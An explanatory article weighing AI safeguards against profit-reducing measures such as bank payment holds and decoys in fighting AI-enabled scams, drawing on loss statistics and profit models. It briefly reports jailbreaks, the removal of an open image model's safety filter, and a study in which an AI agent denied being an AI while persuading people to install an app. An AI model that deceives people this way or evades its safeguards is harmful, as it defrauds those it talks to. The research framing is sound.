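# Supply-side and demand-side measures against AI-enabled fraud and abuse

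## What are supply-side and demand-side measures?

Supply-side and demand-side measures are two ways to fight scams, spam, fake reviews, sexual deepfakes and disinformation made with generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, voices or video on request. A supply-side measure makes an AI capability harder or more expensive to obtain for abuse. For example, a company can train its chatbot to refuse requests for phishing emails, or a government can ban apps that undress people in photographs. A demand-side measure reduces what abusers earn, which gives them less reason to seek out AI tools. For example, a bank that holds a suspicious transfer for a day makes a chatbot less valuable to a scammer without changing the chatbot itself.

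All these abuses existed before generative AI, and AI performs only some of the steps in each. Following one scam from start to finish shows which steps.

### The stages of a scam

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a yearly summary of what the public reports to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes the usual course of a cryptocurrency investment scam. A scammer contacts the victim by text message, on social media, through an advertisement or on a dating app, and quickly moves the conversation to a messaging service. There the victim often joins an investment group whose members pose as industry insiders. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, which shows fake profits. The scammers offer loans so that the victim can put in more. When the victim tries to withdraw, the scammers demand taxes and fees, take those too, and disappear. Organised criminal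 groups in Southeast Asia run most of these schemes, using trafficked people as forced labour.

Two stages of a scam happen out of the victim's sight. Before the first message, the scammers have to obtain tools: phone numbers, social media profiles, a website, and perhaps a language model to write the messages. After the payment, they have to turn the victim's money into money they can spend, a step called the cash-out. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual route, through cryptocurrency wallets and "mule" accounts. A mule account is a bank account in the name of someone else, often an unwitting person recruited through a job offer or a romance scam.

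| Stage | What the scammer does | Measures that act there | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain tools | Signs up for an AI model; gets phone numbers, profiles, a website | Identity checks on AI users, account bans, bans on a type of AI tool | Supply-side |
| Write the approach | Drafts messages, makes profile pictures or a fake celebrity video | Refusals, filters on requests and outputs | Supply-side |
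| Reach people | Sends texts, places calls, buys advertisements | Spam filters, call blocking, advertiser checks | Demand-side (delivery control) |
| Hold the conversation | Builds trust, shows fake profits | Refusals and monitoring where a model writes the replies | Supply-side |
| | | Warnings to the public, decoy victims | Demand-side |
| Take the payment | Persuades the victim to send money | Bank warnings, delayed transfers, rules on who bears the loss | Demand-side |
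| Cash out | Moves the money through mule accounts and wallets | Account freezes, action against launderers | Demand-side |

The decoy victims in the table pose as easy targets and keep scammers talking, to waste their time and learn which accounts they use. Scambaiters do this, and language models can now do it in bulk. Satyam and colleagues divide the conversation into trust-building, a hook, a request for payment and disclosure of an account to pay into. A scammer moves to the next step only while the other party still looks like a real victim, so a decoy has to stay convincing through the early steps to learn the account. In the paper's simulations, scamming stops being profitable once decoys make up a large enough share of the people scammers talk to. This result comes from a mathematical model with assumed values and may not hold for real gangs.

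At the payment stage, victims often send the money themselves, as in an authorised push payment scam, where the scammer tricks the victim into making a bank transfer. Some of the costliest impersonation scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and end with people moving their savings to "protect" them, according to the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). Satyam and colleagues explain that such payments are hard for a bank to spot because the right customer is using the right password on the usual device.

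### Whose demand?

The demand side of AI-enabled fraud and abuse is the abuser's demand for tools, rather than anything the victim wants. This demand derives from the payoff, which is whatever the abuser gains and keeps, in money, influence or gratification. A scammer has less use for a language model when fewer victims pay, just as builders order fewer bricks when fewer people buy houses. Satyam and colleagues make the underlying assumption explicit by treating scammers as rational economic agents who avoid unprofitable targets. The assumption fits an organised gang better than it fits a teenager who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate and earns no money from it.

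Some markets also have paying customers. A shop that wants five-star reviews may pay a broker, who may use a language model to write them. Fining shops that buy reviews can indirectly reduce the broker's income, and so the broker's incentive to use the model. Apps that make sexual deepfakes also have paying customers, as do firms that run disinformation campaigns.

Delivery controls, such as spam filters and checks on who may buy advertisements, stop abusive content from reaching people. They belong on the demand side because a message that nobody sees earns nothing. How much a batch of messages earns depends on the conversion rate, which is the share of people approached who end up paying or complying. For most scams this rate must be very low. In the survey behind Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), 41% of American adults said that they encountered an attempted scam every day, while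 6% had personally lost money to one in 2025. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026), written for the Associated Press, reports another survey from early 2026 that put the share with daily attempts at 58%. A filter that stops nine messages in ten leaves the scammer with a tenth of the replies for the same effort. A scammer can respond by sending more messages if they cost almost nothing, so cheap AI text matters to delivery controls too.

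Other writers classify measures differently. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) arranges them along a "Misuse Chain", in which society can limit the capabilities that misuse requires, reduce the harm once misuse happens, or respond afterwards, for instance by punishing the culprit. The paper counts identity checks for social media accounts as limits on capabilities, since an influence campaign needs accounts that look authentic. If measures are instead sorted by whether they act on generative AI or on the abuser's return, the same check is a delivery control. Scammers also need payment processors, but cutting one off is a demand-side measure because it takes away their income without acting on the AI.

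### Safeguards and ways round them

Most supply-side measures are model safeguards. The company that runs a model can train it to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its use, and close abusers' accounts. Anderljung and Hazell add two earlier measures. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data, so that the model is bad at the abusive task, and check new users against lists of known scammers.

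These safeguards also burden legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell call this balance the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", and warn that a restriction can reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse. Their example from 2023 is a filter on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 that blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden in a funny hat. The balance is especially hard to strike for fraud, because a scam message can look much like an honest one. For example, a business or a scammer could send the same email asking a customer to confirm a payment.

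Safeguards also have to withstand people who try to get past them. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, for example by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. Jailbreaks are largely unnecessary with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run it without the developer's supervision. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

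Whether a safeguard matters also depends on uplift, meaning how much more an abuser achieves with AI than with the other means available. In the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, the alternative to AI is a trafficked worker at a keyboard, so the uplift is the difference between that worker's output and the model's. If writing isn't the bottleneck, the step that limits how much abuse takes place or how much it earns, better writing adds little. A measure that works may also cause displacement, where the abuse shifts to another tool, method, place or victim. Both approaches face this problem. A fraudster banned by one AI company can open an account with another, and one whose victims' bank transfers are blocked can ask for cryptocurrency.

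### How large the losses are

People reported $20.9 billion in cyber-enabled losses to the FBI for 2025, up 26% from 2024, in 1,008,597 complaints. About $17.7 billion of this came from fraud, and the rest includes losses from data breaches and ransomware. Investment scams caused the largest losses, at $8.6 billion, of which $7.2 billion went to cryptocurrency schemes like the one above. Business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a hijacked or imitated account to get a company to wire money, cost $3.0 billion, and fake technical support cost $2.1 billion. These totals include fraud committed with and without AI. Complaints that mention AI account for $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses, but victims often cannot tell whether AI was used.

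The Federal Trade Commission keeps a separate count. Its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), puts reported fraud losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion, from 3 million reports. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because the FBI's complaint centre supplies data to the commission's database.

Both omit losses that victims don't report, and estimates of the full total vary widely. Gallup estimated $68 billion for 2025 by multiplying the share of adults who said they had lost money to a scam (5.8%), the adult population (267 million) and the average loss ($4,371). The average is the least reliable of these because it rests on a few hundred victims, and a handful of very large losses pull it up. Across all the scams in the survey, including those that hit other members of a household, the median loss was only $500. Gallup's 95% interval runs from $33 billion to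 $114 billion. Gallup's funders include JPMorganChase and Meta, a bank and a platform with a stake in who gets blamed for scams. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the FBI's total by 7.1 to reach $148.2 billion. The FTC has said that the true cost for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion. For older adults alone, the FTC (2025) estimated between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion for 2024, depending on the method.

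### Why loss figures are weak evidence

Reported losses are an unreliable guide to whether a measure worked, because most victims never tell the authorities who compile the figures. Gallup found that 79% of scams came to someone's attention, usually a bank's, but only 13% reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal law enforcement. The FTC cites a lower figure from an older study of mass-market fraud, in which 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. Small losses are the least likely to be reported. In the Gallup survey, victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to federal authorities, compared with 20% of those of $2,000 or more. Estimating unreported losses from the share of victims who report will therefore overstate them.

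The share of scams that victims report changes over time, and the measures under study can change it, so trends in reports can be misleading. If victims always reported 13% of scams, a one-third fall in scams would produce a one-third fall in reports. But Gallup found that 75% of victims who told nobody had thought a report would not help them get their money back. Suppose that a country has 1,000 scams a year, of which victims report 130, and then requires banks to refund them. Scams fall by half, to 500, but the prospect of a refund leads victims to report 30% of them. The official count rises to 150, so the policy looks like a failure even though it halved the harm. Reports can also fall without a fall in scams, if victims give up on an agency that never helps them.

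Counting rules also change. The FBI introduced its AI category in 2025, so there are no earlier figures to compare. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. The eightfold rise from 2023 to 2024 probably reflects changes in how people filed complaints, or how analysts sorted them, more than an increase in the number of phishing messages criminals sent. Bagdoyan (2026) reports in *Consumer Protection*, testimony for the US Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), that the government has no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of losses. The auditors recommended creating both, but the FBI disagreed.

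Dollar totals can also shift because of a small number of people with large losses. The FTC attributes the growth in reported losses since 2020 largely to a sharp increase in losses of $100,000 or more. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports to its database grew by about 15% and the reported losses by about 25%. A measure could spare thousands of people a $300 loss without visibly changing such a total. Studies that compare similar groups with and without a measure, or that count scam messages and advertisements directly, deserve more trust than comparisons of national totals before and after it.

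### The disagreement

Researchers, companies and officials disagree about which side to focus on. Those who favour restricting AI tools point out that a refusal or a ban acts before anyone is hurt, and that the company running a model can see misuse that no single bank or victim could piece together. Opponents answer that a scammer who loses access to a chatbot can use an open-weight model or hire a writer instead, but every scam for money has to collect the money somewhere. The FTC finds it difficult and expensive to pursue fraudsters abroad, so it prioritises suing the American companies that serve them. Defenders of restrictions reply that scammers can also switch payment methods, and that an abuser who wants gratification or political influence may have no payment to block. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict capabilities where other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and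 a targeted restriction exists. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI is the limiting factor in a given kind of abuse, and how easily the abuser can replace whatever a measure takes away.

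## When should restricting a tool work better than reducing the profit?

Whether raising the cost of abuse works better than lowering its earnings depends on how large each is. A simple model of a scammer's profit makes the comparison precise. The model assumes that abusers stop when their earnings no longer cover their costs, so it suits scams, spam and paid fake reviews better than sexual deepfakes or propaganda.

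### A model of a scammer's profit

The expected profit from each person approached is:

profit = (conversion rate × payment × share kept) − cost per approach

The share kept is what remains of the payment after banks block or recover some of the money and launderers take their fee. The cost per approach is everything the scammer spends to contact and talk to one person, including any spending on AI. Suppose one person in 100 pays $200 and the scammer keeps 60%. The income per person approached is 0.01 × $200 × 0.6 = $1.20, so the scam is profitable only if each approach costs less than that.

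| Term | Measures that change it |
|---|---|
| Conversion rate | Spam filters, call blocking, advertiser checks, public warnings, decoy victims |
| Payment | Limits on how much a customer can send to a new payee |
| Share kept | Blocked transfers, recovered payments, account freezes, action against launderers |
| Cost per approach | AI refusals, account bans, identity checks on AI users |

The scammer's income is the product of the first three terms, so halving any one of them halves it. The cost is subtracted from this, so raising it matters only if the cost is large compared with the income.

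A supply-side measure can also lower the conversion rate if the scammer has to use less persuasive messages. For example, losing a good model might halve the number of people who pay, which would hurt the scammer as much as a bank blocking half the payments. How often this happens depends on AI's uplift. Treating AI purely as a cost simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out this effect.

### A worked example

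In one common scam on sites such as Facebook Marketplace, the seller offers free furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) had language models act out this scam. One of the models, GLM, cost at most 0.4 cents per conversation, including both the seller's and the buyer's messages. Suppose a scammer pays this price, has no other costs and keeps the whole $70.

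If one person in 1,000 pays, the scammer spends $4 on AI per payment. Restrictions that make AI twenty times as expensive raise that to $80, and the scam loses money. If one person in ten pays, the scammer spends 4 cents on AI per payment. The same restrictions raise that to 80 cents, which leaves the scammer with $69.20.

| Profit per 1,000 conversations | One in 1,000 pays | One in ten pays |
|---|---|---|
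| No measures | $66 | $6,996 |
| AI costs 20 times as much | −$10 | $6,920 |
| Banks block or recover 50% of payments | $31 | $3,496 |
| Banks block or recover 95% of payments | −$0.50 | $346 |
| AI costs 20 times as much and banks stop 50% | −$45 | $3,420 |

Stopping half of the payments leaves both scams profitable, but it halves what victims lose, provided the scammer doesn't make up the difference by contacting more people. Stopping 95% of the payments ends the scam that has few victims and removes 95% of the profit from the one that has many. The rise in the price of AI removes about 1% of the profit from the scam with many victims. Price alone would end that scam only if AI cost 1,750 times as much, compared with 17.5 times for the scam with few victims.

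To work, a price rise also has to cover every capable model. In Squire's experiment, a conversation cost about 0.1 to 4.1 cents, depending on the model, so a scammer whose usual model went from 0.4 to 8 cents could switch to a cheaper one. Human labour also limits the effect of a price rise, because if a worker could hold the same conversation for $1, no scammer would pay more than that for AI to do it.

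The example leaves out several costs. Squire notes that a working scam also needs a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. The example also omits the scammer's time and the risk of arrest. If these add $1 per conversation, the scam in which one person in 1,000 pays loses money from the start, whatever AI costs. The scam in which one in ten pays earns $5,996 per 1,000 conversations, and a twentyfold rise in the price of AI reduces that to $5,920. Stopping half of the payments instead reduces the profit to $2,496, and stopping 95% turns it into a loss of $654. The more a scammer has to spend on other things, the smaller the share of payments that must be blocked to make the scam unprofitable, and the less AI's price matters.

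### Why scammers look for gullible people

A scammer doesn't have to pursue everyone. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, modelled the choice of whom to pursue. Some people are "viable", meaning that they will pay if the scammer pursues them. Each of them brings a net gain G, and each attempt on anyone else loses the cost C. If a fraction d of the population is viable, pursuing everybody pays only when

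d > C / (G + C)

For example, if 1% of people are viable, the gain from a success must exceed 99 times the cost of a failure. This condition matches the profit model because G + C is what the scammer keeps from one payment before subtracting costs.

A scammer who can't profitably pursue everyone needs some sign of who is likely to pay. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but once someone replies, a person has to keep writing back, and many who reply realise it is a scam before they send any money. An absurd story about a fortune in Nigeria puts these people off at the start. It also puts off some who would have paid, but the scammer loses less from them than he saves by not writing to people who would never pay. In an online collection of such emails that Herley examined, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% named a different West African country.

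The same reasoning implies that a fall in the number of viable people causes an even larger fall in the number of victims. In one of Herley's examples, a success gains the scammer nine times what a failure costs, and the scammer can guess, imperfectly, who is viable. When 10% of people are viable, the most profitable strategy is to pursue 82% of those viable people. When only 1% are viable, it is to pursue just 34% of them, because reaching the rest would take too many conversations with people who aren't viable. A tenfold fall in viable people therefore produces a 24-fold fall in victims. This favours demand-side measures, since a person whose bank will stop the payment is no longer viable.

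Cheaper conversations weaken this protection. In the case where 1% of people are viable, if a conversation cost a tenth as much and victims paid the same amount, the scammer would again do best to pursue 82% of viable people, and the share of everybody else bothered would rise from 1.3% to 18%. In the furniture scam, at $1 per conversation, pursuing everyone is profitable only if at least one person in 70 sends the money. At 0.4 cents, one in 17,500 is enough. A scammer with labour this cheap has little reason to put off sceptics with a ridiculous story, and can use a plausible one that draws in more careful people. Herley wrote before chatbots could hold such conversations, so this is an inference from the formula rather than an observed change in scams.

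Decoy victims also deter scammers less when each conversation costs less. Suppose one real target in ten pays $70. To wipe out the profit, decoys would have to make up 86% of a scammer's contacts if each conversation costs $1, but 99.94% if it costs 0.4 cents. Decoys may now be more useful for collecting scammers' account details than for wasting their time.

Collecting the money from a scam doesn't become cheap in the way that talking to victims does. Herley points out that criminals can steal passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage money mules. If AI makes conversation nearly free, cashing out becomes a larger share of the total cost and a more likely bottleneck.

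### AI as an input to crime

A scammer's demand for AI is what Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), called derived demand. Using the example of plasterers on new houses, he asked when a shortage of an input would raise its price sharply, which happens when producers keep buying it almost regardless of price. He gave four conditions: the input has no good substitute, customers will pay more for the final product rather than go without, the input is a small part of total cost, and suppliers of other inputs will accept much lower prices when production falls.

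John Hicks turned these rules into a formula in 1932. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give a simple version, which assumes that producers can buy as much of the other inputs as they like at a fixed price:

λ = σ + κ(η − σ)

Here λ is the percentage by which use of the input falls when its price rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily producers can substitute other inputs. κ is the input's share of total cost, and η is the percentage by which sales of the final product fall when its price rises by 1%.

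Marshall reasoned that producers are insensitive to the price of an input that makes up a small share of their costs. A 50% rise in plasterers' wages adds little to the cost of a house, so builders pay it. Hicks found that this holds only if customers can give up the product more easily than producers can switch inputs (η > σ). *The Importance of Being Unimportant* (Peirson, 1988) explains this condition. When producers can switch more easily, a small cost share makes demand for the input more sensitive to price.

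AI can account for very little of a scam's cost, such as about 0.4% in the furniture scam with $1 of other costs per conversation. With κ near zero, the formula reduces to roughly λ = σ, so a scammer's demand for any one AI tool depends almost entirely on the alternatives. Suppose η is 2 and the tool's price rises by 10%. If good alternatives exist (σ = 5), scammers use the tool about 50% less. If hardly any exist (σ = 0.1), they use it about 1% less. In both cases, the cost of running a scam rises by only 0.04%, and the number of scams falls by about 0.08%. An AI company could therefore see misuse of its own product fall sharply while the amount of fraud barely changed.

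The formula works best for small price changes. Chirinko and Mallick show that Hicks wrongly treated the cost share as fixed, and that when the share can vary, easier substitution does not always make demand more sensitive to price. The correction is usually small when the share is near zero, but a twentyfold price rise would raise AI's share in the furniture scam from 0.4% to about 7%.

The rule about final demand needs adjusting for scams, because they have no customers. The closest equivalent of η is the share of scams that become unprofitable when costs rise by 1%. It is high when many scammers barely break even and low when most earn far more than they spend. Brokers of fake reviews have customers, and can pass higher AI costs on to shops that badly need reviews. If the shops can do without reviews, the brokers have to absorb the increase or sell less.

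Marshall's condition about other inputs matters because scammers buy many inputs besides AI. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, traces the suppliers behind a spammer who advertises counterfeit handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts from people who pay for proxy servers, workers to solve CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out bots) and foreign SIM cards that receive verification texts. Selling the handbags also takes web hosting, card processing and a manufacturer. Many of these suppliers have no lawful customers. If more expensive AI led to fewer scams, they might cut their prices to keep the business, which would leave scammers with more to spend on AI. A fall in scam income would not free up money for AI in this way, because it reduces what scammers can pay for every input at once. Thomas and colleagues argue for attacking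 these dependencies, and studies of spam payments have tested the idea on card processing.

Removing an AI capability that a scam cannot do without would stop the scam, however small the capability's share of the cost. Similarly, if builders cannot do without plasterers, losing half the plasterers halves the number of houses built. But if scammers can still buy the capability illegally, the restriction only raises its price, and they can afford a large premium for an input that normally costs almost nothing. If one person in ten pays $70, and AI is the only cost, a scammer could spend up to $7 per conversation on stolen accounts or a black-market service before losing money. Restricting a tool should therefore work best when abusers cannot do without it and so few people supply it that none of them will sell it illegally.

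### When friction matters more than price

Some obstacles can stop a scammer who is willing to pay more. Replacing a banned account may cost only a few dollars, but if the ban comes in the middle of 50 conversations, the scammer may lose all 50 victims. Refusals do similar damage in long conversations. If a model refuses 5% of messages at random, and each refusal ends the conversation, 86% of three-message conversations reach the end but only 36% of twenty-message ones do. In the profit model, this unreliability lowers the conversion rate, so it reduces total income instead of adding a few cents to the cost. It should hinder a fully automated investment scam, which can run for weeks, more than a scam that asks for a delivery fee. A scammer who watches the conversations can step in or pass the refused message to another model, but AI was supposed to replace that human attention.

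Setting up an alternative takes effort too, and this is a bigger obstacle for small operators. Suppose setting up an open-weight model costs $500 in equipment and time. A scammer who earns $66 per 1,000 conversations needs about 7,600 conversations to recover the money. That is a small expense for a gang that holds millions of conversations, but it may keep a beginner from ever starting. People with weak motives may also give up. Someone who would make a sexual image of an acquaintance with one tap on a phone may not bother to install software and learn to use it.

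Uncertainty also deters people with little money. In Herley's example, an attack costs $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out before finding a victim, even if the attack would pay in the long run. Cheap AI removes most of this risk, because 1,000 conversations at 0.4 cents each cost $4. Unpredictable bans and refusals restore some of the risk, because a beginner cannot tell whether the next attempt will work or the whole plan is hopeless.

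### Does abuse simply move elsewhere?

Criminologists have measured displacement mainly for burglary, theft and street violence. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or less rewarding, for instance with better locks. It found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in 27%, where crime also fell outside the area or group the measure covered. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction.

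*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviews 43 studies of measures in medium-sized and large areas and also finds that displacement was uncommon. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) draws on 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places and concludes that they push little crime into nearby areas.

*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from CREST, a British centre for security research, reports some sign of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it. That share is higher than Guerette and Bowers's, probably in part because a study counts if it shows even one small sign. Diffusion of benefits appeared in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it, though researchers may be more likely to look where they expect to find it. CREST also warns that many of the studies have weak designs.

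Most of this research is about whether crime moved to nearby areas, which limits its value for AI. A scammer can switch chatbots in a minute, much faster than a burglar can get to know a new area. Tactical displacement, where offenders change their method, is a closer match, but CREST found very little research on it. Two studies reported it among burglars after households improved their doors and other defences, and one reported that pirates changed tactics when protection at sea increased. Tighter security at the port of Rotterdam changed who committed the crime, as port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking. The evidence shows that crime does not always move elsewhere, but it includes no estimate of how much moves when a tool is easy to replace.

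### US controls on methamphetamine ingredients

Drug policy provides a better-measured case of restricting an input. Producers in the United States made methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Few companies supply these chemicals because making them takes a complex industrial process.

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted that supply. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. They found no substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and drug arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months. In a conclusion that Shostack quotes in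 *It's hard to change a market*, they attribute the initial success to the small number of suppliers and doubt that the approach would work for drugs such as cocaine and heroin, whose supply is less centralised.

Later controls had less effect. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) studied laws that 35 states passed between 2004 and 2006 to limit sales of cold medicines, usually by capping purchases, keeping the products out of customers' reach and asking for identification. Because states acted at different times, the researchers could compare those with a law to those still without one. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36%, with the largest reduction among small ones, but the researchers found no rise in the drug's price, no significant change in positive tests among workers and hospital patients, and no change in drug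 arrests. Users apparently bought methamphetamine from other places, including Mexico. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no evidence that a stricter law, which made the medicines available only on prescription, affected the price either.

Methamphetamine producers had already adapted to restrictions several times. A 1988 federal law controlled the chemicals as bulk powder but left out processed forms such as tablets. A 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets. Laws in 1996 and 2000 limited larger sales but exempted blister packs, and producers turned to ordinary cold medicines. In the longer run, production moved abroad. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites US Drug Enforcement Administration figures showing that domestic production fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015 as Mexico became the main supplier. Between 2007 and 2015, the price of a pure gram fell from $152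 to $66, and average purity rose from 56% to 92%.

The controls still did some good. Methamphetamine laboratories produce toxic waste, so Dobkin and colleagues count the fall in their number as a success in itself. Halving hospital admissions, even temporarily, also spared many people harm. A restriction on AI could likewise reduce one kind of abuse, or delay it while banks and platforms prepare, even if it does not lower total fraud for long.

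Training a leading AI model also takes an industrial effort that few companies can manage. While only those companies have a given capability, restricting it could have a large effect, as the 1995 disruption did. Once someone releases an open-weight model with the same capability, restricting it becomes harder than controlling ephedrine. A scammer who has downloaded the model can keep using and copying it, while a drug laboratory has to replace the ephedrine it uses.

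## How much does generative AI add to fraud?

Restricting AI can reduce fraud only by as much as AI adds to it. AI could add to fraud by making a scam more convincing, so that a larger share of targets fall for it, or by making it cheaper to run. Measuring either effect requires comparing the same scam with and without AI. Evidence that criminals use AI is much easier to find, but it doesn't show how much AI adds to fraud, because they may be using a chatbot for work that a person or a template did equally well before.

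### Phishing emails

A phishing email imitates a trusted sender to get the recipient to click a link or give up a password. Spear phishing tailors the email to one person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested spear phishing on 101 people, mostly from universities, who had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails. The study split them at random into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click the link. Emails by human experts got 54% to click, as did emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and AI emails with some human correction got 56%. AI seemed to have caught up with human experts since *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), in which 30–44% of people clicked links in emails written by GPT, against 69–79% for emails that followed an expert's rules.

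The tie is weaker evidence than it looks because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering a research collaboration, while the AI looked up each recipient and wrote to them individually. Each group also had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind a result of 54% could be roughly 35% to 72%. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), a journal version, reports the same experiment.

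A far larger field test found that people still write better spear phishing emails than AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Given only an email address, their system searched the web, wrote a profile of the person, chose a plausible sender and composed a message. A security researcher did the same by hand for 100 people, spending seven minutes on each.

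| Type of email | Recipients | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

AI made no detectable difference for generic emails. The comparison isn't perfect, since the human-written email was about a password and the AI-written one invited staff to fill in a survey, but it gives no sign that poor writing had been limiting mass phishing.

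Personalisation raised clicks, though probably by less than the near-tripling the paper reports. Everyone who received a personalised email had some information about them online, while most recipients of generic emails had none, and people with and without an online presence may behave differently. About 600 people with an online presence received generic emails, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Recipients of AI-personalised emails clicked about 1.7 times as often as that group.

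The larger gain is in cost. An AI-personalised email cost about 3 cents, or 30 cents per click. If the human writer earned $20 an hour, each of their emails would cost $2.33 and each click nearly $10. Even at $2 an hour, a click would cost about 96 cents. AI makes it affordable to personalise emails to thousands of people who would not have been worth seven minutes of a skilled writer's time. Czybik and colleagues generated the AI emails with open-weight models on their own hardware. They used a commercial model, GPT-4o, only to write sample emails for training one of the open models.

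Recipients seem to respond to the personal detail. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a user study in which people rated AI-written emails as less suspicious the more personalised they found them. Participants knew they were judging the emails, so their ratings are weak evidence of how someone would react to the same message in an inbox.

Older people are frequent targets of fraud. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California, in collaboration with Reuters. The volunteers were sent 268 emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked. Because a chatbot wrote every email, the experiment shows that AI can produce phishing that some older people will click on, but not that it works better than what scammers already send. A click also does not necessarily lead to a loss. One of the 12,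 a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

### Winning a victim's trust

Romance-baiting scams depend on conversation much more than phishing does. The scammer spends weeks becoming the victim's friend or partner, then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 2025) had 22 people each chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. The participants believed both were human, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent sent short messages with typing errors and delays, and had instructions to deny being an AI. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks.

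On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a fake investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% (ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (four people). Participants also reported more trust in the AI, which several described as a good listener, and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who lacked a professional scammer's experience and a trafficked worker's fear. The two partners also recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity, which could account for part of the gap. Participants had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time, and installing an app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The experiment makes it likely that a model can build trust with a target,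 but it is too small and too artificial to show that a gang using AI would take more money than one using people.

### Could AI replace the workers in scam compounds?

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of whom had been trafficked. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them, mostly by following scripts. Once a victim trusted them, these workers had to hand the conversation to senior staff, who took the money. Most of the work before this handover is writing messages, which a language model could in principle do.

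So far, AI assists these workers more than it replaces them. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, and 30 mentioned using VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach it. Workers paste in the victim's messages to get a draft reply, polish their tone, or translate into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese. Some compounds had begun testing whether one worker could hold several AI-written conversations at once. No insider described a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

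They named cost as the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. A whole conversation in Squire's experiment cost a few cents at most, but the free-furniture scam it tested takes only a few messages. A romance scam lasts for weeks, and the model has to process some of the history again for every reply, so each conversation costs more. The interviews ended in 2025, and the cost comparison may have changed since.

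If AI does take over the chatting, losses need not rise in proportion. Suppose it lets each of the roughly 260 chat workers in that operation handle twice as many conversations. The gang could steal the same amount with half as many chat workers, which would raise its profit without increasing victims' losses. To steal twice as much, it would need twice as many people willing to pay, and its senior staff and money launderers would have to handle twice the work. Insiders thought the final stage too important to leave to a machine, so it could become the new bottleneck.

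Signs that AI was replacing chat workers would include a compound whose income held steady while its chat workforce shrank, or seized servers with logs of AI agents that kept up conversations for weeks unaided. A worker using ChatGPT to translate messages is not evidence of replacement. A fall in recruitment would be ambiguous, since raids also make compounds shrink or move. To show that automation had also raised losses, researchers would need to find more victims, or larger payments, in gangs that automated than in similar gangs that hadn't.

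### AI in spam and reported fraud

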